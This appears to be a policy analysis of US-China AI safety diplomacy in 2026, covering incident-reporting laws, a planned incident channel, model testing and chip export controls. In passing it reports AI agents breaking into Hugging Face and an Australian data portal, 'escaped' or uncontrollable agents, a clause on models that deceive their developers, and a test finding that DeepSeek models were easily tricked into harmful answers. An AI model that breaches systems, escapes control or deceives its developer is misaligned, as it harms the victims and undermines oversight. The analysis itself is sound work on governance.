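| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | "Critical safety incidents", including loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
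| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| China's measures on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Organisations that run networks | Larger cybersecurity incidents | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Companies offering these services to the public in China | Illegal content and illegal use | No fixed number of hours |

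The American rules in the table apply to AI developers, but they are state laws. California's emergency services office receives the reports and may pass them to the federal government, but does not have to. The Californian law also defines loss of control narrowly. An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government data portal in June 2026 would probably not count, because it hurt nobody, as far as is known. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their own developer.

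China's reporting deadlines are much shorter, and the reports go to national or provincial authorities that answer to Beijing. But the cybersecurity measures mainly apply to the organisation whose network suffers the incident. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a server in Ohio, the company might have no clear duty to tell anyone in Beijing. The measures on generative AI do require the company to act, but they mostly cover what a service produces or what its users do with it.

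Either government could therefore learn of an escaped agent late, or from the victim, which makes it hard for either to promise to call the other promptly.

### Whether the channel is open

Neither government has announced that the channel is open or has been used. In the September texts, they only agreed to establish it, although the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it a "nuclear-hotline-style" channel. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi pede cooperação dos EUA para manter IA sob controle humano* (2026), a report in Brazil's Jornal do Comércio, still listed the channel's details among the subjects for discussion. China's account of the meeting does not mention the channel.

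The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on the nuclear hotline on 20 June 1963, with an annex that set out the cable route, teleprinters and encryption equipment. The line was working by the end of August, about ten weeks later. By early December 2026, roughly as much time had passed since the September announcement, but Washington and Beijing had not published a name, an office or a definition. An AI channel needs hardly any equipment, so the delay is probably over what it is for and who should run it.

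The two countries' armed forces already have working channels of the kind that the AI officials lack. Military officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under an agreement on safety at sea, according to Global Times. They reviewed how well both sides had followed written rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027. The AI officials do not yet have a similar text for judging incidents. A separate military group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

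Neither defence ministry has announced that AI is on the agenda of these military talks.

### Testing models before release

Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Both governments already test models, but for different things.

In the United States, the main body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Since 2024 it has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their models before release. It looks mainly for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a framework for assessing frontier models, according to *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026). Mondaq describes the framework as voluntary, so a company that declines an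 assessment can still release its model. NSPM-11, however, requires agencies to test the AI they use for national security.

Chinese companies must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessment follows the national safety standard for generative AI. Several hundred services have registered. The requirement applies to services for the public in China, so a laboratory can use a model internally, or offer it only abroad, without registering.

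China's compulsory tests deal mainly with what a chatbot says, while the voluntary US tests deal mainly with what a model could help someone do. The two governments might benefit from sharing their experience, but neither would gain a check on the dangers it tests for least unless it also changed its own rules.

There is no public record of the two governments exchanging methods or results, though American testers have examined Chinese models without being asked. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found them much easier than American models to trick into giving harmful answers, and it also measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Chinese engineers could read the results, but Beijing was unlikely to see the report as friendly because it came with a warning from the Commerce Secretary against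 relying on Chinese AI.

The two governments could also hold an exchange without announcing it. If officials compared slides on testing in November, the first public sign might be similar wording in the two countries' national standards.

### What outsiders cannot check

Much of the evidence that either government may have acted against the shared statements concerns the United States, partly because such evidence is easier to find there. Congress publishes its laws, reporters obtain memos, and freedom of information requests have sometimes brought out earlier editions of the targeting doctrine. But the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018, and the public knows of the 2026 edition only because Bloomberg saw a copy. A Chinese document with the same sentence about "completely autonomous systems" would be far less likely to reach a newspaper, so the lack of such evidence against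 China is not a sign that its forces are more cautious.

Good access to documents would not settle the matter either, because autonomy is often a setting. A software change invisible to satellites can allow a drone that used to wait for its operator's approval to attack without it. A foreign inspector who examined the drone before the change would learn only that it was able to wait. After an attack, investigators could sometimes reconstruct the decision from the drone's records, but only if its owner handed them over. Outsiders have even less access to nuclear command systems.

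The incident channel's failures could be easier to see than its successes. Governments have good reasons to keep a successful warning quiet, so a working channel might look the same from outside as one that was never set up. But if an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese port and Beijing first heard about it from the port, Chinese officials would have good reason to complain publicly that the US hadn't warned them.

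## Why some agreements were reached and others were not

Neither government has published records of its negotiations on AI, so outsiders cannot know why Xi accepted a sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima, or why Chinese officials attended the ministerial meeting in Seoul but did not sign its statement. They can only test each proposed explanation against the texts the two governments accepted or declined. Each of the usual explanations fits some of these decisions but is hard to reconcile with at least one.

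### Vague and costless wording

The simplest explanation is that the US and Chinese governments sign whatever requires nothing of them. Liu calls the result of the May 2026 summit "a mutually useful ambiguity", and the phrase describes the agreements at Bletchley and New Delhi and the two UN resolutions of 2024 almost as well. China did not sign the more detailed Seoul Ministerial Statement, which is also consistent with this explanation.

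How little an agreement required does not fully explain whether it was reached. Washington refused to sign the Paris statement, which required little, and voted against a UN panel that had no power to regulate. The promise the two presidents made in Lima in 2024 would have required no more of them at Woodside in 2023, but they did not make it then.

This explanation may still fit the Paris statement and the UN panel, since both arguably had a downside for Washington by strengthening the case for international control of AI. But if anything a government dislikes counts as a downside, no case could ever count against the explanation.

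### Keeping chips out of the talks

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Beijing has brought up the restrictions whenever it could. If this dispute blocks agreement, talks should fail when chips are on the agenda and succeed when they are not.

The main evidence comes from the 2024 talks in Geneva. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives much the same account. McGuire led US policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* adds that some Americans complained privately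 about the Chinese delegation, and that a few months later the United States left China out of a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco.

In New York in September 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Within a week the two governments had announced a dialogue and an incident channel. Beijing had not dropped its complaint about chips. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three Shanghai university researchers and published by Fudan University, called chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity in the AI dialogue.

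A harder test came on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to rent time on the best American chips, which they could not buy. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that will give companies based in China, or in other listed countries, more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, although companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. The rule does not cover the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

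The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Bessent's Treasury was therefore tightening limits on China's access to computing power while he led the talks with China on AI safety.

Beijing accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and threatened countermeasures, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The meeting went ahead anyway, on the day the rule took effect. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes that neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's readout mentioned chips. The readout promised more cooperation on AI. The next day, in the interview where he claimed an agreement on humans in military decisions, Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, Rediff reported.

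The two governments can evidently talk about AI during their dispute over chips, as long as they handle that dispute elsewhere. In October 2023 Washington extended its restrictions on chipmaking machines for China, according to Asia Times (2026), and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration the next month. The dispute better explains what the talks produce than whether they happen. The Shenzhen meeting produced no known new text on AI, and the rule may be one reason, although the presidents had met only eight weeks earlier and expected to meet again in December.

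### Shared exposure to accidents and attacks

Two rivals may cooperate against a danger that threatens both and that neither can control alone. If this is why the US and China agreed, their agreements should follow evidence of danger.

In spring 2026, the American company Anthropic gave a small group of users access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype or an excuse to deny China access. They then began to worry that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. The two governments agreed in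 May to hold a dialogue.

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A commentary from CISS, the Tsinghua University centre, cited the break-in as a reason sustained communication between the two countries had become more vital. It also mentioned that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the agents, a detail that suits a Chinese audience.

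On 21 September, the day after the New York talks, Bessent spoke about the Hugging Face attack. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* quotes him as saying that both sides should agree on the leading dangers, "whether it's uncontrollable agents, whether it's non-state actors". He said that OpenAI's managers, "not a bunch of agents", were responsible for the attack. His point was about liability, and he did not say that the attack led to the talks.

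The attack can't have been the original reason for the dialogue, because Trump and Xi had agreed to hold it two months earlier. The attack better explains how the agenda changed. In May Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. By September he was also speaking of uncontrollable agents and a notification mechanism for national security incidents.

The Bletchley Declaration fits this explanation poorly. No AI system had done anything comparable by November 2023, yet the two governments endorsed stronger language about AI's dangers than any they have jointly used since. Alarm also hasn't made Beijing want to slow down. When American technology executives called for slower development for safety reasons, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering", The Business Times reported.

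Each government also regards the other as a source of the danger. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers linked to China had attacked 30 organisations in an espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. In July 2026 the Washington Examiner reported that the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. The Fudan researchers noted that Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors shifted the subject from rivalry between the two states to a threat both could accept. Shared exposure therefore explains agreement about criminals, terrorists and runaway software much better than it could explain limits on either government's own conduct.

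### Acceptable hosts and mutual support

Who hosts a meeting affects which governments are willing to sign. Britain invited China to Bletchley, although some British allies would have preferred a meeting of democracies. China has many supporters at the UN but few at the military AI summits that American allies organise. Two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, Xi accepted one sentence with similar content in a private meeting with Biden.

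Whether a government accepts a forum depends on who is in office. The UN General Assembly passed the American resolution without a vote in 2024, but the Trump administration opposed the Assembly's AI panel in 2026. Objections to a forum can prevent an agreement, but accepting the forum doesn't guarantee that a government will sign. China took part in the Seoul ministerial meeting without signing, and the United States did the same in Paris.

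The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has helped mostly by giving the American and Chinese presidents a regular occasion to meet. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* pointed out that they had met around APEC's annual summit three years in a row, and they did so for a fourth year around the Shenzhen summit. APEC's own discussions of AI have been more about development than safety.

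China co-sponsored the American resolution in March 2024, and the United States co-sponsored China's in July. This looks like an exchange of favours, but there is no public evidence of a bargain, and well over a hundred other countries sponsored each resolution without needing one.

A similar exchange appeared in 2026, when the two governments agreed to support each other's hosting of the APEC and G20 summits. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that China later signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, which came out of a G20 ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Washington's vote against the UN panel does not fit this pattern, since China had done nothing obvious in that case to end the exchange.

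### Leaders who need results

Presidents want something to announce at the end of a summit, which helps explain why these agreements were reached. The AI talks came out of the Woodside summit, the statement on nuclear weapons out of Lima, and the dialogue and incident channel out of the 2026 meetings in Beijing and Washington.

The September agreement on an AI incident alert system shows how much the deadline of a state visit can help. Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials on Sunday the 20th. On Monday he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line", while *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. By the end of the week both governments had published the commitment in nearly identical words. Officials had been unable to arrange a second round of talks for 28 months, but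 they settled this in days as the visit approached.

Some Chinese commentators thought the US was acting only for domestic political reasons. Before the September talks, the columnist Chen Xia predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", Asia Times reported. He thought Trump wanted a success before the midterm elections in early November, and that the policy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote. The clauses were modest, and the chip rule came about two weeks after the election. But the administration had other reasons to act then. The Commerce Department was under pressure over reports of chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, and Bessent had complained that the department was slow to restrict some Nvidia exports.

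The Busan meeting of October 2025 counts against this explanation, because the presidents had good reason to want a success but announced nothing on AI. The Shenzhen meeting does too, because Trump's party had just lost seats, yet he concentrated on selling farm products. Leaders who need a result will apparently accept one on any subject. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and suggested that both sides might want to start with something easy.

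### What unofficial dialogues contributed

Scholars, scientists and former officials from the two countries kept meeting while their governments did not. In January 2025, Xiao Qian and two other experts affiliated with Tsinghua's CISS took part in an event with Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under Biden (transcript in Brookings 2025). In July 2025, Chinese and foreign scientists in Shanghai signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines that AI must not cross, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials during his visit to China that month.

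Chinese experts pressed for official talks before Trump went to Beijing. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the talks, and that in Munich a month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

Xiao published her proposals on 12 May, just before the summit. She called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrow projects, including exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises on AI-related scenarios, work on shared terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. Four months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, and in November Bessent said he expected exchanges on testing.

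This does not show that she persuaded anyone. Bessent described the notification mechanism as an American proposal, and experts in both countries had similar ideas. Other proposals from the same circle were not adopted. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the Lima understanding to more nuclear powers, but when Russia joined the two presidents in Shenzhen, their declaration left AI out. The two governments have not agreed on any text that contains a red line on AI development.

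The strongest evidence against giving these dialogues much credit is that they continued throughout the gap between Geneva and New York, yet no official round followed. They do seem to have left officials with worked-out proposals, which are useful when a summit is five days away.

### AI in the trade talks

A last explanation applies only to 2026, when the AI talks resumed after becoming part of the trade negotiations. The Fudan researchers attribute this partly to a change of personnel, since David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, moved to a lesser role in March and trade officials were already discussing AI before the Beijing summit.

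It also helps with a problem that Asia Society identified, which is that neither government has an institution that can test models and also has authority over national security, industrial policy and diplomacy. Trade negotiators cannot test models either, but they can get an answer from their president. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China*, people familiar with the discussions said in mid-November that the incident mechanism was not yet working and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. If an agent had escaped that month, trade negotiators would probably have passed on the warning.

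The two governments agreed at Bletchley, in the UN resolutions and in Lima without using the trade channel. That channel was also slow at first. After the Beijing summit, Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. In Busan, the presidents agreed on a trade truce but not on anything about AI.

Combining security and trade can make a government less willing to act on security problems, as CSIS illustrates with an earlier case. In December 2025 the administration shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked intrusion into American phone networks, because officials feared they would endanger the trade deal. For the same reason, it might hesitate to make an embarrassing complaint about an AI incident a week before a tariff deadline.

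### How much the cases can settle

There are about twenty cases, counting summits, UN votes, leaders' meetings and talks, and eight overlapping explanations. Most successes had several causes in their favour. The September channel was vague, required little of either government, excluded chips, followed a frightening summer, had a state visit as its deadline and was negotiated through the trade talks. That one result can't show which of these conditions were necessary.

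Comparing pairs of similar cases is more useful, though only if few things differ between them.

| Cases compared | What stayed the same | What differed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint on military AI and Lima, September and November 2024 | Both presidents, and human control over nuclear weapons | Length of the text, forum, presence of the leaders | China declined, then accepted |
| Geneva 2024 and New York 2026 | Official talks on AI risk | American president, negotiators, place of chips, evidence of danger | No second round, then a dialogue and a channel |
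| UN panel vote and New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | American administration, the month, light obligations | Role of the UN, emphasis on industry | The United States opposed one and endorsed the other |

The two February decisions make the clearest comparison because so little else changed between them. Analysts most often cite Geneva and New York, but that comparison is the weakest evidence because nearly everything had changed.

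The record is also incomplete. Diplomats rarely announce the proposals they drop, so the known failures are mostly those that happened in public. Many of the differences between early and late cases coincide with the change of president in January 2025, which makes other causes hard to isolate. Memoirs or leaked drafts could show what a government was thinking, and detailed negotiating notes from Lima would be more useful than further comparisons between cases.

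### Do the statements matter?

McGuire makes the most developed case for scepticism. He thinks Beijing worries less about terrorists with AI than about falling further behind the United States. In May 2026 he estimated that China was about eight months behind, close enough to believe it can catch up, and he argues that it treats safety talks as a way to obtain technology. He expects China to regard any limit on its AI as a form of arms control, which Chinese military strategists have long distrusted. He also argues that an agreement would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it.

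He approves of the Lima sentence but thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because there is no other military use where both governments would give up the advantages of AI. After the September summit, he told a panel that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, VOA reported.

He explains China's attitude partly through history. He argues that American and Soviet leaders took arms control seriously only after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and signed the hotline agreement and a treaty limiting nuclear tests within nine months. Chinese leaders, he says, have had no similar scare. This account is slightly oversimplified, since the two governments had both signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent. Even so, the Hugging Face break-in was not comparable to the missile crisis.

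McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months, because he thinks Beijing would then want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own. American policy has moved some way towards his plan, since the November chip rule closes one of the gaps he criticised and the AI talks exclude chips, as he advised. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) argues nearly the reverse, that as the gap narrows, it becomes too dangerous for either country to let the other turn its best models into weapons without some understanding of where the red lines are.

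Lee's account of Mythos gives McGuire some support, because an American model that China did not have seems to have made Beijing keener to talk. But on her account, Beijing wanted best practice on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, which fall well short of limits on its own AI development. According to Concordia AI's summary, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that both countries may become less secure the harder each seeks safety through technological advantage. She also says that China would not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States had defined alone.

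Both sides have sceptics. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) called the Beijing summit a "maintenance check" that changed nothing structural. After Shenzhen, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said that summits would not alter the American decision to compete, and that China should not "harbour excessive illusions" (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

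Supporters of the talks mostly accept that the texts are thin, but value the talks for other reasons. Shambaugh (2026), in *Parsing the Results of the Xi-Trump Summit*, sees considerable value in direct exchanges even without detailed agreements. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the talks to work toward a common understanding rather than negotiate outcomes. Paul Triolo thought a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was to learn how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

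A shared vocabulary would matter most in the situation Xiao Qian describes, where a malfunctioning AI system looks like a deliberate attack. Officials who had already discussed how a runaway agent behaves, and knew whom to ask about one, would be more likely to recognise the malfunction before anyone retaliated.

Experience with other channels only partly supports this hope. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. Having a line and years of practice with it did not help once Beijing had decided it was better off not talking. An AI accident might go differently, because the government whose system had escaped would have a strong interest in explaining itself quickly.

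The two camps agree on some next steps. McGuire and Singer both want narrow talks about extreme risks, and both reject any deal that trades chips for promises of safety. They disagree on whether Beijing shares their concern about these risks. Singer points to Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute that has built its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his company's. McGuire expects Beijing to resist any meaningful limit as long as it thinks it can catch up.
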